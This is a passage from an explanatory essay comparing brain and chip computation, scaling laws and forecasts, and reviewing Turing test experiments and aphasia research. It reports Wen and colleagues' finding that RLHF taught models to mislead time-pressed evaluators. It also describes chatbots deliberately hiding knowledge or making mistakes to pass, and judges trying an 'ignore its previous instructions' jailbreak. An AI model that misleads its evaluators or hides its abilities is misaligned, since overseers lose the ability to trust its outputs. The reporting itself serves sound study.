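| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, with 10¹⁵ probably enough | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signal a second |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | Neurons do a great deal of computing internally |

Kurzweil's figure falls within Carlsmith's range partly by luck, since his signalling rate is at least 200 times higher.

There are good reasons to doubt all of these numbers. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites a 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They knew everything the chip did, yet the methods did not give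 a useful account of how it processed information. Counting the brain's parts may therefore leave out much of what matters about them.

Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. That number should be enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and you would still have to build the bridge. His figures assume the computer already has the right software.

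### How the chips compare

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning that it uses 16 binary digits for each number. One H100 matches the brain's computing power by Carlsmith's central figure. Matching it would take 100 H100s at the top of his range, and a million by Dettmers's estimate. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Nvidia has recently begun shipping the generation after that, called Rubin, according to Epoch AI.

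Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips were together equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. That would match the computing power of 15 million brains if each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 150,000 if each performs 10¹⁷. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it rose about sixfold.

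A brain or a computer needs memory as well as speed. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. An H100 can match a brain in speed, but its 80 gigabytes of memory are less than a thousandth of that total, so it would take 1,250 H100s to hold as much.

How fast a chip can move data also matters. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents. This capacity grew 4.6-fold while the chips' raw arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so counting FLOP/s would have missed much of the improvement.

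### A lifetime of computation

An LLM needs far more computation to learn than to answer a question, so it may be fairer to compare its training with a person's upbringing. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform

10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁴ FLOP

in that time. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 such lifetimes. The highest estimate that Our World in Data lists is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶, though many of the newest leading models have no estimate. How many lifetimes this makes depends on the brain's speed:

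| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Thirty years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Astra's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 94,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 940 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0009 |

Astra had more computation than a person across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates. GPT-4 had more at his central estimate, yet it scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities. If the central estimate is about right, GPT-4's failings were not caused by having less computation than a person. Either its training used computation less effectively than a childhood does, or it lacked something that more computation of the same kind would not supply.

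The comparison is unfair to the model in one way, because evolution gave the child a head start. But Moravec points out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits. That is far too few to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so children have to acquire most of their knowledge themselves.

Models also learn things that no child does. GPT-4 could answer questions on law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, a range that it would take many people to cover. Using 20 lifetimes of computation to learn some of what 20 specialists know isn't obviously wasteful, especially since the developer can copy the trained model any number of times.

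### The case for hardware as a signal

Brain-level speed alone is almost no evidence that a machine is intelligent. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and nobody thought it was intelligent. Chip companies would have kept making faster chips for games, films and weather forecasts even if AI had made no progress, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

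Hardware becomes a much better signal once researchers have a method that improves predictably with more computation, as LLM training does. Developers measure an LLM's prediction error, or loss, by how much probability the model gave to the token (word or part of a word) that actually came next. A perfect prediction scores 0, and the score rises as the model gives the right answer less probability. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

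loss = 1.69 + 406 / N⁰·³⁴ + 411 / D⁰·²⁸

N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is how many tokens are in its training text. The 1.69 is error that no model could avoid, because people often could have written something else. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, so training it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, of which about 0.25 is avoidable error. Training a model with ten times as many adjustable numbers on ten times as much text would take 100 times the computation and roughly halve the avoidable error, to about 0.12. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, but theirs also give a drop of roughly half.

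Relationships like this are called scaling laws, and developers rely on them to plan expensive training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Fluency improved along with prediction. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, it asked people to distinguish short news articles written by its models from articles written by journalists. People were right 76% of the time about the smallest model's articles but only 52% of the time about the largest model's, barely better than guessing. The largest model had a similar design but was trained with more than 1,000 times as much computation. This is the best evidence that Moravec was right about something important, since researchers got much better results from a known method by running it on bigger machines.

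But the formula predicts loss, and there is no agreed way to convert loss into general intelligence. A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 might come from slightly better guesses about everything or from a new ability to follow long arguments, and the formula doesn't show which.

### Pinker and Yudkowsky on raw computing power

The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." He was clearly right about most programs. ELIZA, for example, would run faster on an H100 but give the same replies. Some programs do get better with more computation, though, and LLMs turned out to be among them. Pinker's remark is therefore a good reply to predictions of AI based on chip speeds alone, but a weaker one to predictions that also use scaling laws.

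Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to make that kind of prediction in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her biological "anchors" ranged from the computation in a human upbringing (about 10²⁴ FLOP) to all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). She gave most weight to estimates in between, which started from a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used scaling laws to work out how much training it would need. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median estimate was about 2050. In 2022 she brought it forward to 2040.

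Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and AI systems both use computation too, but they may use it so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. In his view, the amount of computation AGI needs depends mostly on what researchers know about how to build it, and each new idea can reduce that amount.

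Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that the anchors were most useful as rough limits. If people can repeat a childhood's worth of computation many times over, and especially if they can repeat evolution's, it would be surprising if they never found a method that worked. This defence is reasonable, but limits that far apart don't narrow the date much. Our World in Data reports that training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, going from the childhood limit of 10²⁴ to the evolution limit of 10⁴¹ takes 27 years.

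Evidence since then has supported the lower anchors. Astra's training used just under 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-trillionth of the evolution figure. Astra still helped to verify a proof on a famous problem in mathematics, so the highest anchors were far too high, at least for that kind of work. This fits Yudkowsky's view that biology is a poor guide to what an AI will need. But he also argued that nobody could predict much from computation, and developers have since found computation very useful for predicting how their next model will perform.

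### How much a learner should need

Large scale may be a sign of inefficiency as well as progress. Joscha Bach would judge a system partly by how little it needs to learn from. By that standard, a model that needs 940 lifetimes of computation to reach a given level of skill looks less intelligent than one that needs a single lifetime.

LLMs do very badly on this measure with text. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, limits entrants to 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by the age of 13. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is about 120,000 times the BabyLM limit.

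At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 13 years, or 4 × 10¹⁵ per word the child encounters. Training Llama took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3 × 10¹² per word. Llama therefore used about 100 times as much computation as the child in total, but less than a thousandth as much per word. Much of the child's computation goes to seeing, moving and playing, but even if only a hundredth of it is used for language, the child still does over ten times as much per word. Children may be able to learn language from so much less text partly because they think so much longer about each piece of it and connect it to what they see and do.

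That suggests developers could use more computation in place of some data, by training models repeatedly on the same text or having them work through it at length. In the 2023 BabyLM contest, the best entry did about as well on a test of English grammar as Llama 2, which was trained on more than 10,000 times as much text. But some of the extra text gives a model knowledge. A model can't learn Belgian case law from 100 million words of children's books and everyday talk, and users expect a chatbot to know such things. By Bach's standard, a chatbot therefore scores worse partly because it knows more than a child does.

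### Hardware overhang

If computing power can reach the level intelligence needs before anyone knows how to use it, the order in which hardware and software arrive may matter a great deal. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument that once human-level processing power is cheap, human-level software will probably follow within two decades. Anders Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives reasons why it might not. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Some ideas may also take time because each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, so 10,000 people working for one year may achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

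Meanwhile, chips keep improving. A hardware overhang is computing power that is already available but that no known software uses well. Shulman and Sandberg argued that the longer it takes to develop software that can use this power, the larger the overhang will grow and the more abrupt the change will be once the software exists.

Suppose a human-level program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the largest project can afford 10¹⁶ when someone first writes it. The project can run ten copies, and needs more chips to run many more. Now suppose writing the program takes ten years longer, and the computing power the project can afford grows 2.5-fold a year. The project will then have about 10,000 times as much, enough to run 100,000 copies on the first day. It could also run fewer copies much faster, a possibility that Salamon (2011) stresses. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software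 should expect a late and very sharp singularity, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one.

This reasoning assumes that just running the first human-level program will strain the available hardware. But LLMs need far more computing power to train than to run. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The same chips could then run more than 100,000 copies of a model that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. So even a developer held back only by hardware would have enough of it after training to run a large workforce of copies. An early arrival of human-level AI might therefore be less gentle than Shulman and Sandberg expected.

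Few chips are idle now and available for such a workforce. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so a developer that wanted 100,000 copies for its own research would have to use chips that now serve paying customers. There could still be an overhang, because the chips in use may be running inefficient software. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting an LLM to perform at a given level has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of that drop, so developers are evidently still finding ways to use their hardware much more efficiently.

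Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems took over the search for such improvements. They might make themselves much more capable without new chips, and so without waiting for factories to be built. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the best objection, which is that AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If testing an idea takes a training run as large as the model it is meant to improve, 100,000 automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. They would wait much less if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, as they already do for a model's prediction error.

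## What Turing test experiments have found

We can predict little about a machine's behaviour from its computing power, but we can observe that behaviour directly in a Turing test. Programs have fooled some judges since the 1960s, but experimenters did not report a machine beating real people in the three-party form of the test until 2025. The same model can pass easily or fail badly depending on its instructions and its judges.

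### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA in 1966. The program looked for a keyword in each message and applied a rule attached to that word. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA swapped the pronouns and replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here." When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum had it play a psychotherapist because a therapist can keep asking questions without seeming ignorant.

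Later programmers also chose characters who had an excuse for strange answers. PARRY, from 1972, simulated a man with paranoia, and psychiatrists who read its transcripts could tell it from real patients only about half the time. Eugene Goostman, which three programmers developed in Saint Petersburg from 2001, simulated a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse gaps in his knowledge and mistakes in his English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, Goostman answered "something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject to Aaronson's job.

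At a contest in London in June 2014, 33% of the 30 judges took Goostman for a human after five-minute chats. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. He used 30% as the pass mark, but Turing had given that figure only as a forecast of how many judges machines would fool in the year 2000. It is also a very low standard. Weizenbaum's ELIZA was nearly sixty years old when it came close to meeting it, with online judges picking the program over a real person in 27% of games.

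### The experiments at San Diego

That result for ELIZA comes from the best-known modern experiments, by two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. They released their findings in March 2025 and published a fuller version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify.

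The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and one to a machine, and had five minutes to question both. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to their length, so that their speed would not reveal which was the machine. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes. The judge then chose one of the two as the human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason.

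After some exclusions, Jones and Bergen had 1,023 games to analyse. They later ran another 396 games with a 15-minute limit, using 205 new people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 in its place. The win rates were as follows:

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
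| GPT-5 with persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life and local slang. But they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

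Earlier successes had come from the two-party test, in which the judge talks to only one party. Jones and three colleagues reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025) that judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time when it had a suitable prompt, but took real people for human only 71% of the time. A two-party score depends heavily on how readily judges say "human", since a judge who always says it would pass every machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to both a person and a machine and has to reject one of them.

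### The persona prompt

A persona prompt tells a model which human character to play and how that character writes. Jones and Bergen's prompt described a young person who was rather introverted, knew a lot about internet culture and used slang. They chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. They then tested the winning combinations of prompt and model on new judges, so luck in the preliminary study can't explain the later results.

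Even the models without a persona prompt had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and details of the experiment that a real participant would know. GPT-4.5 still won only 36% of games this way, about half its win rate with the persona prompt. The persona prompt contained instructions to stop sounding like an assistant, but it didn't make the model better at reasoning.

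One objection is that the researchers passed the test and the model only carried out their plan. Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs some instructions, including ELIZA, and that a developer could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. This seems a sound defence of the pass, since Turing expected people to program the machine specially for the game. But Jones and Bergen accept that it is significant that the models didn't work out a convincing manner for themselves. In UC San Diego's article about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to figure out what that would take.

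A later experiment suggests that newer models can work out how to seem human if someone asks them to. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it for a suitable prompt and then gave it the prompt it had written. According to the prompt, the aim was to seem like a believable ordinary person, not to seem intelligent or helpful. It recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and the odd evasive answer, and warned against lists, balanced arguments and "continual friendly validation". The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

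### What it takes to pass

A machine passes a Turing test when the judges fail to show a difference between it and a human, whereas most experiments try to find a difference. This makes it easy to pass for reasons unrelated to the machine's ability. If every judge flipped a coin, every machine would score about 50%. A machine may also pass because there were too few games to reveal a real difference.

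Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for careless judging. If all the judges had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won 23%. This rules out general carelessness, but some judges could still have been careless. ELIZA would also have won 23% if 46% of judges had guessed, choosing it half the time, and the rest had always recognised it. With that many guessers, a model that attentive judges chose in only 40% of games would win about 45% overall and look almost indistinguishable from a person. Careless judges could therefore have helped a model that finished just below 50%, as LLaMa did with the undergraduates.

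Carelessness can't explain a score far above 50%, because guessing pulls scores towards 50%. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games. Chance would give it about 73.5 wins, with a standard error of

½ × √147 ≈ 6.1 games.

The result is 37.5 games above chance, or about six standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about once in a billion experiments. GPT-5's 89 wins out of 150 in the longer games are only a little over two standard errors above chance. That is good evidence that judges couldn't pick out the human, but weak evidence that they preferred GPT-5.

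The Finnish experiment was much smaller, with 36 judges. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that ChatGPT would fail, because developers have far less Finnish text than English to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Earlier researchers had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns in a similar game. Yet 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

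Judges were correct in 47% of the 36 games, which looks like chance. But with so few games the standard error is 8.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. A model that Finns would identify 65% of the time in the long run would still pass a test of this size about half the time. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT wasn't easy to identify in Finnish, but it is too small to show that Finns are as bad at identifying it as Americans are at identifying GPT-4.5.

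If the test is about being indistinguishable from people, GPT-4.5 arguably failed by scoring 73%, because anyone who knew about the result could do well by choosing whichever party seemed *less* human. Jones and Bergen answer that some people also come across as more human than others, so a machine can resemble an unusually convincing person. They add that the human players had no coaching, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

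### More time and better judges

Jones and Bergen tripled the time limit to see whether five minutes had been too short. LLaMa won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific and 56% of its 15-minute games. The extra time may have helped judges spot it, and in the original games they were somewhat more accurate about LLaMa in longer conversations. But a nine-point drop between groups of about 150 games could easily be due to chance. Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

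Fifteen minutes is still only an eighth of the interview time that the Kurzweil–Kapor rules require, and those rules let a committee choose the judges. Jones and Bergen say that judges might do better if they were experts in AI or psychology, had money at stake, or could practise with feedback. They found no group of reliable judges in their own data, where people who used chatbots often or said they understood LLMs were no more accurate than anyone else.

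Other experiments have found that experience with AI helps. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the listeners most familiar with AI correctly identified 79% of recorded speakers as human or machine, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Experience may teach people how chatbots normally write and sound, which would help much less against a model whose persona prompt tells it to write differently.

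### How judges decide

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games, such as asking about the other party's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and some said they could "just tell".

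Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, which counts against Kapor's expectation that questions about human experiences would expose a machine.

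Kapor's idea may work better with judges who share an unusual experience. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test with rock climbers, where an LLM used climbing slang fluently and got the facts right, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know what another climber would say about fear on a rock face, while most judges in San Diego had no special knowledge of the person they were questioning.

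In Finland, judges were overconfident about language. Across all 178 rounds of questions, they did worse than chance when they relied on grammar, spelling or word choice. In 23 rounds, they gave colloquial Finnish as their reason for thinking a writer was human. They were right in two of those rounds and wrong in 15, and the other six were too uncertain to count.

One judge asked a human and a chatbot what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves. One answered in relaxed spoken Finnish that it was fine if things didn't always work out. The other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge thought the first answer was the human's because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, but the human had written the second. Language usually exposes people who impersonate members of another group, so this would have been a sensible way to judge a human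 impostor. It failed because the judges had an outdated idea of what chatbots can write.

### Tests that machines have failed

Other researchers who used the three-party test with older models got very different results. According to Jones and Bergen, judges in studies by Restrepo Echavarría and by Temtsin and colleagues detected the machine more than 90% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues, in *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), followed Turing's instructions closely. They set no time limit and also ran games in which a man imitated a woman, for the comparison Turing had proposed. All but one of their judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine. This is consistent with the San Diego results, in which GPT-4o without a persona prompt also lost about four games in five. GPT-4 Turbo's failure is weak evidence of whether a newer model with better instructions would fail the same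 test.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and small, freely available models into anonymous four-way chats lasting three minutes. The people identified the other participants as human or model with 72% accuracy. The models' messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged about five words. The people also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the models. The study had only 17 human players and used models much weaker than the leading ones, so it mainly shows that judges in a group chat can use how much and how often each member writes as clues.

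Voice systems did much worse than text chatbots. Li and colleagues recorded people talking to nine systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had 397 listeners judge whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Listeners mistook the systems for humans 7% to 31% of the time. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The recordings date from 2025, so newer systems may do better.

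Raters found that the speech systems were nearly as good as people at staying logical and remembering what the other speaker had said. Their mechanical rhythm, weak emphasis and lack of "um", audible breaths and hesitation gave them away. A system can evidently fail a Turing test for reasons almost unrelated to intelligence. Anyone who treats a pass in text as proof of general intelligence would have to explain why a similar model seems to lack it when it speaks.

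In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM could pass as one particular person, which is a harder kind of imitation. They gave the LLM ten years of private messages from one team member and had it chat with that person's friends and colleagues. The judges chose the real person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, and the machine over a friend imitating the same person in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. With 20 rounds, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. The rules helped the machine, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a roof, and couldn't ask what someone had given them for their birthday.

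### Differences that judges miss

People may fail to tell a machine's words from a person's even when there are differences to find, and the judges in the San Diego games missed a lot. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had software judge 557 pairs of conversations from those games. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, judged 89% of the pairs correctly, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for the original human judges.

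The persona prompt misled the human judges, who were right 69% of the time when the model had no persona and 40% when it had one. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in word choice, did about equally well with and without the persona. Claude identified ELIZA as a machine every time, but GPTZero did so only 59% of the time. GPTZero relies on statistical traces of an LLM, which were little help with ELIZA's fixed rules.

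The Claude result warrants some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than the models it was judging and may have seen their writing during training. The comparison still shows that whether a machine is "indistinguishable" from a human depends on who or what is judging. Students and online workers had trouble recognising GPT-4.5's messages, while GPTZero detected them easily.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain what people miss. Zhao and colleagues collected correct answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, then showed 3,824 people one human and one AI answer each. Half saw answers by GPT-4 and half by GPT-5, and nobody had told either model to imitate a person. Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to tell the human and AI answers apart using 12 features, such as length, punctuation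 and typing errors. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was only slightly harder to recognise from these features.

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's. On a scale where zero means guessing, their score fell from 1.10 for GPT-4 to 0.27 for GPT-5. Many still treated length as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. The best clues were denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it used those clues well and scored about 2 on the same scale. The written answers were very different from a live chat, but the pattern resembles the Finnish one, in that people relied on signs that newer models no longer show.

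### The ELIZA effect and misplaced trust

ELIZA's win rate was 23%, slightly higher than GPT-4o's. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." They expected a machine to be polite and helpful, so they took ELIZA's failure to answer as human bad manners. A standard objection to Turing's test is that the ELIZA effect leads people to see understanding where there is none, but that doesn't seem to fully explain this result, because these judges didn't think ELIZA had understood them.

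The ELIZA effect probably matters more when people know they are talking to a machine and have to decide whether to believe it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people an LLM's answers to factual questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt about answers to which the model had assigned a low probability.

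In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks themselves. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24% for questions about a long text and 18% for computer programs.

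These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones are right more often. A user who trusts every fluent answer will therefore be misled less often, but will be no better at telling which answers are wrong. Trusting fluency makes sense with people, because someone who can talk fluently about kidney disease for ten minutes has usually studied it. An LLM can write a wrong explanation as fluently as a correct one, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct.

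### What the test measures

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a machine fits a judge's idea of a person and avoids the judge's idea of a machine. Segersven and Henttonen describe it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. On either account, the result can change if the judges change. If people learn to expect slang and missing commas from chatbots, the persona that won 73% of games in 2025 might do badly, even though the model is just as capable.

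The scores suggest that the test is a poor measure of general intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain tax law, but without a persona prompt it did no better on the test than ELIZA, which can do neither. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute test although Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing new memories, because a chat that short can't show whether the machine will remember it the next day. The test would be more informative if judges asked harder questions, but most preferred small talk.

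Jones and Bergen resist the conclusion that the models passed by superficial tricks. They argue that although a clumsy style may be enough to make a machine lose, it can't win by style alone, because to win it must seem more human than a real person answering the same judge. This is partly right. No amount of slang would get ELIZA through 15 minutes of questions, so a model must follow a conversation well before its style can help it. But when the model and the person can both do that, a judge may choose the model for its style. The pass shows that the models have at least the understanding that a short, friendly chat requires. That is a good deal more than any program had in 2014, but much less than competence across many kinds of task.

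Knowing too much is now a disadvantage for a chatbot in a Turing test. Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when their reason was that one party didn't know something "any AI should know". Bergen said the models were winning because they made mistakes as a person would, and that he didn't think this was the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. Turing foresaw part of the problem. In his 1950 paper, a machine asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. He explained that a machine playing the game would make such mistakes deliberately, because its speed and accuracy at arithmetic would otherwise give it away. A chatbot now also has to hide how much it knows about law, medicine and most other subjects.

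## Whether skill with language brings reasoning with it

A judge in a Turing test must infer from conversation alone whether the other party has a mind. That inference works for machines only if the skill that produces good sentences also solves problems, or if the two skills tend to occur together. Neuroscientists have studied this question in people for decades, and researchers can now study it in LLMs by examining their internal workings.

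### People who lose language and still reason

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left side of the brain. For sentences such as "The man killed the lion", the men had to choose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. They scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, while guessing would give about 50.

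They could still do arithmetic, including sums in which order matters in much the same way. They could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, work through expressions with brackets inside brackets, and keep producing numbers that were each bigger than the last but still smaller than 2. One of them could calculate even though he could say how many objects he saw only by counting aloud from one, which left him no way to say "zero".

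Arithmetic might be a special case, since people drill it at school. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, therefore gave two people with severe aphasia puzzles in which they had to work out a rule for themselves. Each puzzle showed a list of numbers and a changed version, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7. One patient found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people. On a standard test of reasoning with shapes, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

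Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults (29, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*). In one task, the volunteers judged easy and hard arguments made of similar sentences. One hard argument was: if the block is large, then it is not yellow; the block is yellow; so the block is not large. Both kinds require reading, so any extra activity during the hard ones should come from the extra logic. The brain's language areas showed no extra activity. In another task, finding number rules raised activity in the language areas slightly, by 0.26%, compared with 1.55% for reading sentences instead of lists of made-up words. Rule-finding mainly used the multiple demand network, a different set of areas that is active during many kinds of difficult task.

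*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many results of this kind. Some people with severe aphasia can work out causes, find their way around and understand what someone else believes. Musser adds that some can play chess and compose music. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have some degree of intellectual disability but close to typical language. This second group matters more for judging chatbots, because the worry is that a chatbot might talk well without being able to think.

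Some aphasia researchers disagree. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the famous patients lost mainly grammar and kept much of their vocabulary. The patients it studied, who have trouble even matching single words to pictures, reason poorly. Varley and colleagues' three men each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture, which supports part of this objection. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people whose language was gradually deteriorating did worse than healthy people at following silent videos about characters with false beliefs. Those with the weakest grammar tended to do worst.

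Kean and colleagues reply that the brain's language areas lie close to areas for reasoning, so a stroke or disease often damages both. Patients who lose both abilities may therefore have lost them for separate reasons, but a patient who loses only one shows that the other can work without it. This reply seems right about grammar, which the patients had almost entirely lost. It is less conclusive about words, because the patients still knew many, so the case there depends more on the brain scans.

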